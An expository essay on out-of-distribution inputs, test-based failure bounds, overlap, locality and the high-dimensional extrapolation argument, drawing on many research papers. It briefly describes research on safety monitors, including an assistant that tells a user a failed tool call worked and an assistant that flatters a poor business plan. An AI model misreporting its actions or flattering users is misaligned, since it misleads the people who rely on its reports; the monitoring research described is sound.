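# Knowing when a deployed model has left the support of its training data

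## What it means for an input to lie outside the training data

Developers fit a machine-learning model to a collection of examples, test it on further examples from the same collection, and then release it to users, who supply their own inputs. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different source than the training data, and in-distribution when it comes from the same one. The distinction matters for safety because tests are evidence about the kinds of input the testers tried. Someone who could tell whether a new input lay beyond what training had covered would know when to stop relying on that evidence.

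### Distributions, densities and supports

Statisticians treat a training set as a finite sample from a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every set of possible inputs. When inputs are continuous, any single value has probability zero, so statisticians use density, the probability per unit of length or volume around a point. The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set that contains all of its probability, or loosely, the region the data could have come from.

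A number picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1 has density 1 in that interval and 0 elsewhere, so its support is the interval, and 1.5 lies outside it. A bell curve's density falls off quickly but never reaches zero, so its support is the whole line and no value lies outside it. Whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends more on which source produced it than on where it falls. If a second source yields only numbers between 0.8 and 1, those numbers are OOD with respect to the uniform distribution, even though they all lie within its support.

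### Changes in the inputs and changes in the right answer

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule connecting them to right answers stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the standard example, in which a model learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then given cartoons, where a cat should still be labeled a cat. In concept shift, the rule itself changes. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives examples of both from lending. Rising wages change the incomes that applicants report (covariate shift), and a new loan policy changes which applicants should get credit (concept shift).

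Concept shift is the harder of the two to detect from inputs, because the application form may look exactly as it did before. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls it the hardest type of shift for any learning system, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in what the right answer is. Language models face it too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, observes that the task rule, the tools or the safety policy can change after training. If a developer tightens the policy on questions about drug doses, a familiar question now calls for a different reply, and no measure of how unfamiliar the question is will detect the change.

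When the training and new distributions have different supports, covariate shift and concept shift become hard to separate. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift, or change in the right answer, is then ill-defined. The training distribution defines no right answer for inputs that have zero probability under it, so there is nothing to compare the new answer with.

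### One model, several training sets

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives typical proportions for a recent system. The largest model in the family was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens and then trained on about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen ones. Post-training on selected tasks came last, and each stage started from the model produced by the previous one.

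Alignment training is the part of this later training that aims to make the model behave as intended, through examples, human or AI feedback, or safety data, and it is small compared with pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family whose developers published all of its data. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The fine-tuning set for the smaller of the two reasoning models had about 2.27 million examples, and about 4% of them (roughly 90,000) concerned safety. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all of Olmo 3's post-training at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining total.

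"The training data" of a deployed language model is ambiguous, and an input can be common in pretraining yet absent from alignment training. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built a set of tests around this gap in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. In one example, every call to an outside program in the safety data succeeds, but at test time a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. Pretraining text surely contains plenty of error messages, but the safety data contains no example of such a lie labelled unsafe. Feng and colleagues concede that not all their test cases are new relative to pretraining, but argue that models learn which behaviour is acceptable mostly from post-training. Their results lend this some support, because classifiers they trained to recognise unsafe conversations often missed the kinds of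 failure held out of training.

It is much harder to find an input that is also new relative to pretraining. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this difficulty by using a toy model trained from scratch on machine-written children's stories, which should contain no spelling mistakes, so a misspelt word is new to the model. Hardly any examples this clean exist for a model trained on a large part of the web.

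### Why the support is of little use for text

The mathematical definition suggests a tidy test: check whether a text lies in the support of the training distribution. The model's own probabilities cannot settle this. A language model first computes a score z for each token and then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token has positive probability after every text. The probability of a whole string is a product of these probabilities, so it is positive too. Even gibberish is therefore inside the model's support, though it is very improbable under the model.

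Training also discourages a language model from giving any token zero probability. The penalty for a token that occurs is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. This penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a model does better to leave a little probability everywhere. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) accordingly describes a language model as a mixture of the true distribution of text and a nearly uniform one. One can then try to recover the true support by discarding words whose probability is below some cut-off. But true continuations can be arbitrarily improbable, so only a cut-off that keeps every word is certain to keep them all.

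The training sample does not show where the support ends either. The missing mass is the probability that the next example does not appear in the sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews the classical way to estimate it, which is to take the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once. If 300 of 1,000 collected questions occur once, the next question from the same source has roughly a 30% chance of being absent from the collection. Long documents almost never repeat word for word, so for them the estimate approaches 100%, which means a new document is normally absent from the training set even when it comes from the same source. The estimate gives only the total probability of the missing texts and does not identify them.

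Tokenization provides a case in which an input is known to lie outside the training data. Most language models use a fixed procedure that always cuts the same string into the same tokens. GPT-2's version turns "the" into a single token, never into "t" followed by "he". *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that no training corpus of any size will contain the two-token sequence. The sequence is therefore outside the support when text is represented as tokens, even though it spells a very common English word. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports what happens when models receive text cut up at random in this way. Performance fell moderately, with Qwen-2.5 keeping 93.4% of its usual performance averaged over benchmarks, Llama-3.1 87.7% and OLMo-2 73.1%.

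### Low density and long distance depend on the representation

In practice, researchers replace the support with something they can compute. They treat an input as outside the training data if it falls in a region of very low density, or if it is far from the training examples. For text, they usually measure density and distance in a network's representation space, where each input is a vector of internal activations, often a few thousand numbers long.

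The choice of space can change whether an input looks unusual. Suppose half the texts in a collection are between 1 and 100 words long and the other half are between 100 and 10,000. Measured per word of length, the short texts are on average a hundred times as dense as the long ones, so a long text looks unusual. On a logarithmic scale, the two ranges are equally wide (0 to 2 and 2 to 4 in powers of ten) and equally dense, so a long text doesn't look unusual. In one dimension, a change of scale z = f(x) turns a density p(x) into p(x)/|f′(x)|, so stretching a region lowers its density. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that under mild conditions some reversible change of coordinates makes the density completely flat, and others reverse the ranking of points from common to rare. This problem remains even when the true density is known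 perfectly.

*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) notes that a definition of out-of-distribution based on support survives any reversible change of coordinates, while one based on a density threshold does not. The support definition therefore doesn't depend on arbitrary choices, but nobody can apply it, at least for text. Other geometric questions depend on the choice of representation, as density thresholds do. These include whether an input falls within the convex hull of the training points (the smallest convex set containing them all) and how many variables describe the data locally (their intrinsic dimension).

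Even in a fixed representation, someone has to decide how much an input must differ from the training data to count as out-of-distribution (OOD). In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) progressively brightened a standard set of small photographs, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. They see no principled way to choose the brightness level at which the photographs become OOD.

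### Scores, thresholds and error rates

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each input a score, which is higher for inputs less like the training data, and flags those above a threshold. Suppose five familiar inputs score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and four OOD inputs score 1.5, 5, 6 and 8. With the threshold at 4.5, the detector flags three of the four OOD inputs, a recall of 75%. It also flags one of the five familiar inputs, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 7.5 removes the false alarm but lowers recall to 25%.

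The AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Here the OOD input scores higher in fourteen of the twenty pairs, so the AUROC is 0.70.

A deployed detector runs at a single threshold, usually a strict one because most traffic is ordinary. Feng and colleagues set theirs to flag 1% of safe, familiar conversations, which would still mean 10,000 false alarms per million such conversations. A detector with a respectable AUROC can still have poor recall at such a strict threshold. Feng and colleagues also measure recall as the share of unsafe conversations caught, whereas the usual OOD benchmark measures the share of OOD inputs caught. Unsafe conversations and OOD inputs can be quite different sets.

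### Rare, new, uncertain and badly handled inputs

People who call an input "unfamiliar" may mean that it is rare, that it is of a new kind, that the model is unsure about it, or that the model behaves badly on it. These properties often occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but each can occur alone.

A rare input is one that the training source produces only occasionally. For example, ytterbium might come up only twice in a large set of chemistry questions. A question about ytterbium's chemical symbol would be rare, but it is a familiar kind of question, and a decent model would answer it confidently and correctly.

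An input's rarity in the training data is not enough to determine whether it came from another source. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two bell curves of the same shape, one for the training data, centred on 0, and one for another source, centred on 2. The values −2 and 2 are equally rare in training, so the training density alone cannot distinguish them. But 2 is about seven times as probable under the other source as under the training source, and −2 is about four hundred times less probable.

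Feng and colleagues tested novelty without misbehaviour by translating 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, a language missing from their safety data. Their safety classifier correctly passed all 500, with no score above the alarm threshold. When they added a detector based on distance in the classifier's representation, the combination flagged 98.4% of the same conversations. These flags correctly identified novel inputs but were false alarms about danger.

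A classifier can be uncertain about familiar inputs. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, show several objects, and Li and colleagues found that classifiers spread their probability over several labels for such pictures. These pictures are not unusual in the training source, but more than one label is right. The opposite error, high confidence on an unfamiliar input, is more worrying. For example, a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if the picture contains the features that separate the two animals.

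A model can behave badly even on inputs that resemble its training data. Suppose a user shows an assistant a mediocre business plan and asks for an opinion, which must be among the most ordinary requests, and the assistant confidently calls the plan brilliant. Training on user feedback can produce this kind of flattery, so more training on such requests would not necessarily help.

Guérin and colleagues measured how much of the problem lies in this last category for image classifiers. They simulated a perfect OOD detector, which flagged every OOD image and no others, and counted how many of the classifier's mistakes it caught. Even when the OOD images all belonged to classes the classifier had never seen, the detector missed more than 7% of the mistakes in most experiments. It did worse when the OOD images were distorted or tampered-with versions of familiar ones. They conclude that researchers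 should judge a monitor by how well it catches errors rather than how well it detects novel inputs. This is easy to do with labelled photographs, but with an assistant's conversations somebody first has to decide which replies count as errors.

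## What training and testing can guarantee, and where the guarantee stops

A statistical guarantee about a model is an upper limit on how often it fails, given certain assumptions. The limit can be very low for inputs from the source the testers sampled, but it rises quickly for inputs from elsewhere, and testing provides no limit for some inputs.

### Clean results on the same distribution

Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 prompts drawn independently from the same source that users' prompts will come from, and the model handles all of them acceptably. It may still fail occasionally. If its true failure rate is r, the probability that it passes every test is (1 − r)^10,000, which is 5% when r is about 0.03%. A higher failure rate would produce a clean result less than one time in twenty, so statisticians call 0.03% the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate.

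If a model passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for these researchers, warns that a trial with no adverse events doesn't show that the treatment causes none.

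A low failure rate can still mean many failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries, so a model with a million conversations a day and a failure rate of 0.03% would fail about 300 times a day. Very rare harms also take many tests to rule out. Putting a failure rate below one in a million takes three million prompts without a failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 prompts without a harmful response are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%. But the same result on 520 prompts, the size of the benchmark AdvBench, hardly distinguishes a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because it is 77% as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one.

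These figures assume that the tests are independent. In the stress-testing paper, each model answered each of 90 prompts 100 times, giving 9,000 answers per model. If failures depend mostly on the prompt, 9,000 answers without a failure are evidence about only 90 prompts, and the upper limit on the failure rate for new prompts is about 3.3% instead of 0.033%. The limit also doubles if the judge misses half of all failures.

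Developers can often fix the failures they know about, so they may worry less about how often a model fails than about whether it will fail in a new way. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts the missing-mass estimate to this question. After each test, the method updates an upper limit on the chance that the next run will show a failure mode not yet seen. This limit stays valid whenever the developer stops testing, whereas ordinary confidence limits become unreliable if the developer keeps checking them and stops at the first good number. Developers can't set the limit before testing begins, because a system with enough rare failure modes could keep producing new ones on almost every run. The basic method requires independent draws from the deployment distribution, and an extension allows for shifts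 that the developer already knows about.

Fitting the training data supports a weaker guarantee than passing fresh tests, because training picks a model that does well on the training examples. Learning theorists correct for this by counting the models that training could have picked. Suppose there are H candidates, and training returns one that makes no errors on n independent examples. A candidate with a failure rate above r makes no errors on them with probability at most (1 − r)^n, so the chance that any such candidate does so is at most H(1 − r)^n. With 10,000 examples and about a million candidates, we can be 95% confident that the chosen model's failure rate is at most about 0.17%. But a network with eight billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2^(128 billion) possible settings, and for that many candidates the same formula gives no useful limit. More refined versions give tighter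 limits, but they usually still assume that the training examples and later inputs come from the same distribution.

### When the deployed inputs come from elsewhere

Let p(x) be the density of the test inputs, q(x) the density of the deployed inputs, and f(x) the chance that the model fails on x. The failure rate in deployment is

∫ f(x) q(x) dx.

Now split the deployed inputs into those outside the support of the test distribution and those inside it. Let s be the share outside. The model might fail on all of these, so they contribute at most s. Inside the support, q(x) equals p(x) multiplied by the density ratio q(x)/p(x). If this ratio is never more than B, these inputs contribute at most B times the tested failure rate r. Therefore

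failure rate in deployment ≤ s + B × r.

If 5% of deployed inputs lie off the support and the ratio is at most 10, the 10,000 clean tests give a bound of 5% + 10 × 0.03%, or about 5.3%. Ten times as many clean tests would lower the bound to 5.03%, but no number of tests can bring it below 5%, because two models can behave identically on the support even if one behaves perfectly everywhere else and the other always fails there. Both would get the same results on every test from this distribution, so the developer couldn't tell from the tests which one is about to be deployed.

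The argument assumes that a given input carries the same risk in testing and in deployment, which rules out concept shift.

It also needs a finite B, which may not exist even when the two supports are identical. In the earlier example of two bell curves, suppose the test inputs follow the curve centred on 0 and the deployed inputs follow the one centred on 2. Then s is zero, but the density ratio is about 7 at x = 2, 400 at x = 4 and 22,000 at x = 6, and it grows without limit. The developer can still get a bound by choosing a cut-off for the ratio and treating all inputs above it as off the support. With a cut-off of 10, 44% of deployed inputs are above it, so the bound is about 44%. With a cut-off of 200, about 5% are above it and the rest contribute at most 200 × 0.03%, or 6%, so the bound is about 11%. More tests would help here, unlike in the previous example, but the bound is still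 hundreds of times higher than it was for inputs from the test distribution. Language models may be closer to this case, since their support excludes no string.

### Overlap, and why it becomes implausible with many variables

Researchers who study cause and effect face the same problem. To learn from hospital records whether a drug works, they compare treated and untreated patients who are alike in age, medical history and other recorded variables (covariates). If doctors gave the drug to everyone over 80, the records contain no untreated patients of that age. Researchers therefore assume overlap, meaning that for every combination of covariates the probability of treatment is above 0 and below 1. Strict overlap requires this probability to be between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above 0.

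The condition also applies to testing if deployed inputs take the place of treated patients and test inputs take the place of untreated ones. When the two are mixed in equal proportions, strict overlap with η = 1/11 is equivalent to their density ratio being between 1/10 and 10.

Small differences between test and deployed inputs compound when there are many covariates. Suppose each of many independent yes-or-no features is present in 50% of test inputs and 55% of deployed ones. With one feature, inputs that have it are 1.1 times as common in deployment as in testing. With 25 features, inputs that have all of them are 1.1^25, or nearly 11, times as common, though few inputs do. With about 460 features, even the median deployed input is 10 times as common in deployment as in testing. The representations inside language models often have thousands of coordinates.

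D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) prove a general version of this in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. Strict overlap limits the mean difference per covariate between the two groups, and this limit shrinks as 1/√k, where k is the number of covariates. For independent covariates measured in standard deviations, and η = 1/11, the limit is about 2.85/√k. The groups can therefore differ by at most 0.28 standard deviations per covariate, on average, with 100 covariates, and by at most 0.03 with 10,000. A developer who assumes overlap in a large space therefore assumes that test and deployed inputs are almost identical in nearly every respect.

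The limit need not shrink if the covariates are so strongly correlated that a few underlying factors account for most of their variation. Overlap in a short summary of the covariates is also enough, if the summary captures everything that distinguishes the groups. For example, if users differed from testers only in how often they asked about each topic, the developer would only need to test every topic.

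However, it is hard to know whether a summary is good enough. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that recording more covariates makes it more plausible that the compared cases are alike in everything that matters, but makes overlap less plausible. With language models, a coarse description such as "a coding question" has plenty of overlap, but users' coding questions may be harder than the testers'. The full text of the prompt omits nothing in it that could matter, but hardly any deployed prompt exactly matches a test prompt.

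A developer can detect some violations of this assumption. If the density ratio never exceeds 10, no classifier can label an even mixture of test and deployed prompts with more than 95% accuracy. A classifier that reaches 98% on fresh examples would refute the assumption. Failing to build such a classifier wouldn't confirm the assumption, since one might still exist.

When overlap fails, researchers often discard the cases outside it (trimming) and draw conclusions only about those that remain. A developer could similarly have the model decline inputs outside the overlap, but this may leave few inputs for it to answer. D'Amour and colleagues show that if the best classifier can tell two groups apart 99% of the time, at most 11% of an even mixture of the two can have density ratios between 1/10 and 10.

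### The locality assumption

Any limit on failures off the support needs an assumption that connects behaviour there to behaviour on known inputs. The usual one is locality, the idea that a model behaves similarly on nearby inputs. Mathematicians express it as a Lipschitz condition. If x′ is the nearest input with a known failure rate, then

f(x) ≤ f(x′) + L × distance(x, x′)

for some constant L. Let L be 0.1, and suppose that the model never fails at x′. Its failure rate is then at most 5% at a distance of 0.5 and at most 20% at a distance of 2. At a distance of 10 the limit reaches 100%, so the guarantee has run out.

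Locality would greatly tighten the earlier bound, which had to count the 5% of inputs off the support as failures. If those inputs are all close enough to known good inputs that L times the distance is at most 2%, they contribute at most 2% of 5%, or 0.1%, and the total falls from 5.3% to 0.4%. This improvement requires no additional tests, so it is only as trustworthy as the locality assumption. Whether alignment training produces behaviour that is local in this sense is an empirical question.

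### Asking for help when far from known inputs

If a guarantee weakens with distance from known inputs, a system could act by itself near them and ask for help elsewhere. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, analyse an agent that makes a series of decisions, any of which could be catastrophic. At each step, the agent can ask a mentor to show what they would do. It never observes how dangerous its actions are, so it learns only from the mentor. The aim is to avoid catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor while asking for help at a shrinking share of steps.

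This version of locality concerns the mentor's advice. Suppose the agent is in situation x and can take either the mentor's action for x or the mentor's action for another situation, x′. The assumption is that the two actions' chances of avoiding catastrophe differ by at most L times the distance between x and x′. This is an assumption about the world and the mentor, and it doesn't require a neural network to behave smoothly.

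Locality alone is not enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help on a vanishing share of occasions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. They divide the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into many small sections and choose the safe action separately for each, so advice about one section doesn't help with the others. With a million decisions, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1, at least 9,000 sections never get a question. The agent can only guess there, so it makes roughly 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake reduces safety by only 0.0025 percentage points on average, because locality limits the harm a mistake can do within such a narrow section. Together, the mistakes reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe to about one in 77,000, while the mentor would have avoided it with certainty.

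A positive result is possible if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that isn't too flexible. The usual measure is the VC dimension d, which for two possible actions is the largest number of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every combination of actions. The inputs must also be spread out, so that none of their distributions is more than 1/σ times as concentrated as some fixed reference distribution. (A stricter condition on the policies, finite Littlestone dimension, removes the need for spread-out inputs.)

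The algorithm works as follows:

1. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action, based on the mentor's earlier answers.
2. The agent finds the nearest stored input for which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If this input is farther away than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.
4. Otherwise, the agent takes the proposed action. It also asks at random from time to time, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

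The learning algorithm keeps mistakes infrequent, and the distance check keeps each mistake cheap, since a mistake within distance ε costs at most Lε. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the sharper version of the result. With inputs in n dimensions and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), the total expected loss of safety relative to the mentor is at most of order

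L × T^(−1/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ),

and the expected number of questions is at most of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + 1/σ + Dⁿ),

where D is the largest distance between any two inputs the agent meets, and Dⁿ stands for its expected value. As T grows, the total loss goes to zero and so does the share of decisions on which the agent asks. They also extend the result to agents that must earn rewards as well as stay safe, in environments where an action can permanently close off later options.

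The number of dimensions makes this difficult. The table below gives the share of questions implied by the power of T alone, without the factors in brackets.

| Dimensions | Share of questions over a million decisions | Decisions before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^4 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^22 |
| 100 | 93% | 10^202 |

These are upper bounds, so an actual agent might need fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues trace the exponent to the number of questions needed to cover an n-dimensional space. Their agent begins with no knowledge, and they suggest that starting with existing examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

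A more basic objection is that nobody knows L or the right distance. The algorithm can run without a value for L, because the threshold depends only on T and n. But L multiplies the loss of safety, so without it an operator can't calculate whether a million decisions are enough to make the danger small. Tests can only give a lower bound on L. If two inputs 0.1 apart have failure rates of 0% and 50%, L is at least 5, but the failure rate could rise more steeply somewhere between the tested inputs.

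The choice of distance is at least as hard. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-rays, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, locality might fail for a distance based on width. They answer, correctly, that a more nuanced encoding would treat the two spots as dissimilar, but finding one requires knowing roughly where the risk jumps, which is part of what the agent was supposed to learn. Setting the distance between any two different inputs to 1 even makes locality true by definition, with L = 1, because probabilities never differ by more than 1. But then no new input is close to a known one, and the agent has to ask every time.

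Plaut and colleagues require only the distance from a new input to the nearest relevant stored input, not a full encoding. They acknowledge that computing this distance perfectly is like having a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which remains a major open problem. The theorem therefore shows how useful such a detector would be without showing how to build one.

### Knowing an answer without being near it

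An agent can also decide when to ask without using distance, if it knows enough about the rule it is learning. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learner that must either answer accurately or reply "I don't know". It sees the right answer after each "I don't know", and must keep the number of these replies below a fixed limit even if an adversary picks the inputs.

The simplest method keeps a list of all the rules that fit the observations so far. The learner answers when all the remaining rules agree, and otherwise says "I don't know". It then sees the correct answer, which eliminates at least one rule. In one example, one of a bar's n regulars starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. A learner that memorises the outcome for each group may need 2ⁿ observations, or 1,024 for ten regulars. One that keeps a list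 of possible pairs needs fewer than 90, because there are only 90 ways to choose a troublemaker and a peacemaker.

An example with linear rules shows that distance from the training data can be misleading. The cost of an item is a fixed weighted sum of its three features, with unknown weights. The learner has seen that (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and (1, 0, 0) costs 1. By subtraction, (0, 1, 1) must cost 2. By scaling, (100, 100, 100) must cost 300, although it is far from both observations. But (1, 0, 0.1) could cost anything, even though it is only 0.1 away from an observed item, because the observations determine only the sum of the second and third weights.

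This certainty depends on the true rule being on the list, and the method may have to answer "I don't know" very often. For rules that require several of n yes-or-no conditions to hold together, a learner that may guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while one that must never be wrong may need to say "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times. With 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million "I don't know" replies. Large neural networks can represent so many rules that many different ones fit the training data.

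### Extrapolation uncertainty

Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, measure how much the training data leave undetermined for a class of language models. They take all pairs of models in the class that give identical predictions on every training sequence, and ask how much the two models in a pair can disagree on a sequence at most δ away from the training sequences. The largest possible disagreement is the extrapolation uncertainty U(δ). They measure disagreement by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next tokens. It is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no token in common. (They use "support" for the set of sequences observed in training, which is narrower than the support of the distribution that produced them.)

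U(0) is zero, and U(δ) never decreases as δ increases. If the class contains every possible model, U jumps to 1 once δ is large enough to reach one new sequence. If every model in the class obeys a Lipschitz condition with constant L, measured in total variation, then U(δ) is at most 2Lδ, because two models that agree at a training sequence can each change by at most Lδ between that sequence and the new one. The definition therefore includes locality as a special case, but it also covers classes like the linear rules above, in which some distant inputs have only one possible answer.

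Cen and colleagues propose to reduce this uncertainty by randomly altering the prompt, for example by inserting synonyms, during both training and generation. They prove that U becomes zero if every unfamiliar prompt, once altered, has the same distribution as some altered training prompt. In simulations, their method also reduced errors on words that had never appeared in the first position of a training pair.

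Zero uncertainty means only that the models agree, and they may agree on a wrong answer. Replacing every prompt with random text meets the condition perfectly but makes the model useless. Milder alterations have weaker guarantees. When the alteration replaces tokens at random, the bound guarantees an improvement over all distances for a 100-token prompt only if each token has more than a 99.5% chance of replacement. It is also unclear how to calculate U for a large model, since this requires searching through all the models that fit the training data equally well. Training a few models and comparing them gives only a lower bound on U.

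### No guarantee is not the same as failure

A bound of 5.3% is an upper limit on the share of deployed inputs on which the model fails, not a prediction of that share. It allows for complete failure off the support because the tests can't rule that out, but it is also compatible with a model that never fails there. Even when the models that fit the training data disagree widely, the deployed one may extrapolate correctly.

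The training of Feng and colleagues' safety classifier gave no guarantee for Swahili, but the classifier flagged none of the 500 harmless Swahili conversations it was tested on. By the rule of three, this result supports an upper limit of about 0.6% on how often it would wrongly flag harmless conversations translated in the same way. The test didn't measure how many dangerous Swahili conversations the classifier would miss.

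## The argument that high-dimensional learning is always extrapolation

Statisticians call prediction between known data points interpolation and prediction beyond them extrapolation, which they usually consider riskier. If models failed mainly when they extrapolated, a developer could draw a boundary around the training data and stop trusting the model outside it. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue that the usual boundary would not work for this because almost every input a modern model receives lies outside it.

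### The convex hull

The usual boundary is the convex hull of the training points, the smallest convex set that contains them all. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. For numbers, the hull is the interval from the smallest to the largest. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the shape a rubber band takes when it snaps tight around them. In any number of dimensions, a point z lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of the training points,

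z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, check this with linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear conditions. The check is practical even in many dimensions, because it never has to work out the faces of the hull.

Balestriero and colleagues say that a model interpolates on inputs in the convex hull of its training data and extrapolates on all others. Machine-learning researchers also use "interpolates" in a different sense, to mean that a model fits its training data with zero error. The hull depends only on the training data, so two models trained on the same data extrapolate on the same inputs, even if they behave differently.

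A nonlinear change of coordinates can change which points lie in the hull, although stretching, rotating or shifting the space cannot. Suppose a dataset describes squares by side and area, and the training squares have sides 1 and 3, giving the points (1, 1) and (3, 9). A square of side 2 is the point (2, 4), which is outside the hull because the line between the training points passes through (2, 5). On logarithmic scales, the three points fall on one line with the new square between the other two, so it is inside the hull.

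In one dimension, extrapolation is rare. If a new number comes from the same source as N training numbers, each of the N + 1 is equally likely to be the largest, and likewise the smallest. The new number therefore falls outside the training range with probability 2/(N + 1), or about 0.2% for 1,000 training numbers.

### The steps of the argument

Balestriero and colleagues argue as follows:

1. A model interpolates on an input if the input lies in the convex hull of the training points, and otherwise extrapolates.
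2. As the number of dimensions grows, the chance that a new input lies in the hull goes to zero, unless the number of training points grows exponentially.
3. Real data have too many dimensions for any feasible training set to keep up, and so do the representations that networks compute from them.
4. Deployed models therefore extrapolate almost all the time.
5. These models nevertheless perform well, on some tasks better than people.
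6. Extrapolation in this sense is therefore no sign that a model will fail.

"Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" argues that interpolation "almost surely never happens" above about 100 dimensions. The paper disputes the common belief that an algorithm performs worse as it moves from interpolation to extrapolation.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) had already made the geometric point. It uses the same definition and observes that, for data of high intrinsic dimension, generalising requires extrapolating even when the new data come from the same source as the training data. It credits this to a 2009 work by Hastie and colleagues. The reason it gives is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional object is near its surface. The outer 5% of a disc's radius contains about 10% of its area, but in a 100-dimensional ball the outer 5% contains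 99.4% of the volume, because the inner ball that remains has 0.95^100, or 0.6%, of the volume. Nearly all random points from such a ball therefore lie close to the surface, and few have training points on every side.

### How many training points would be enough

A new point lies outside the convex hull of the training points exactly when a hyperplane separates it from all of them. In two dimensions, the hyperplane is a straight line with the new point on one side and the training points on the other.

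Suppose the training points and the new point x all come from a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, so each coordinate is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared distance of x from the centre is then a sum of d squares that average 1 each, so x is about √d from the centre. Now cut the space at x, at right angles to the line from the centre to x. A training point falls beyond the cut if its value along that line exceeds √d, which has probability roughly e^(−d/2). With far fewer than e^(d/2) training points, probably none is beyond the cut, so x is outside the hull. With far more, every cut through x probably has training points beyond it, so x is inside.

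Brazitikos, Giannopoulos and Pafis (2022), in *Threshold for the expected measure of random polytopes*, turn this reasoning into a proof that covers other distributions too. Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018), in *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes*, state the Gaussian result as a limit. For any small ε above 0, as d grows, the expected share of new points inside the hull goes to

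- 0 if N is at most e^((1/2 − ε)d),
- 1 if N is at least e^((1/2 + ε)d).

The crossover is near e^(d/2), which is about 3.3 million points in 30 dimensions and 5 × 10^21 in 100.

The theorem determines only the exponent, and the number of training points needed in practice is larger than e^(d/2). Balestriero and colleagues quote an exact formula for Gaussian points, due to Kabluchko and Zaporozhets, which implies that enclosing half of all new points takes roughly 400 million training points in 30 dimensions and 4 × 10^24 in 100. The share of new points enclosed also rises gradually as the training set grows. In 20 dimensions, where e^(d/2) is about 22,000, 50,000 training points enclose about 12% of new points and a million enclose about 45%. Brazitikos and colleagues show that the logarithm of N, the number of training points, has to rise by an amount proportional to √d for new points to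 go from mostly outside the convex hull to mostly inside it.

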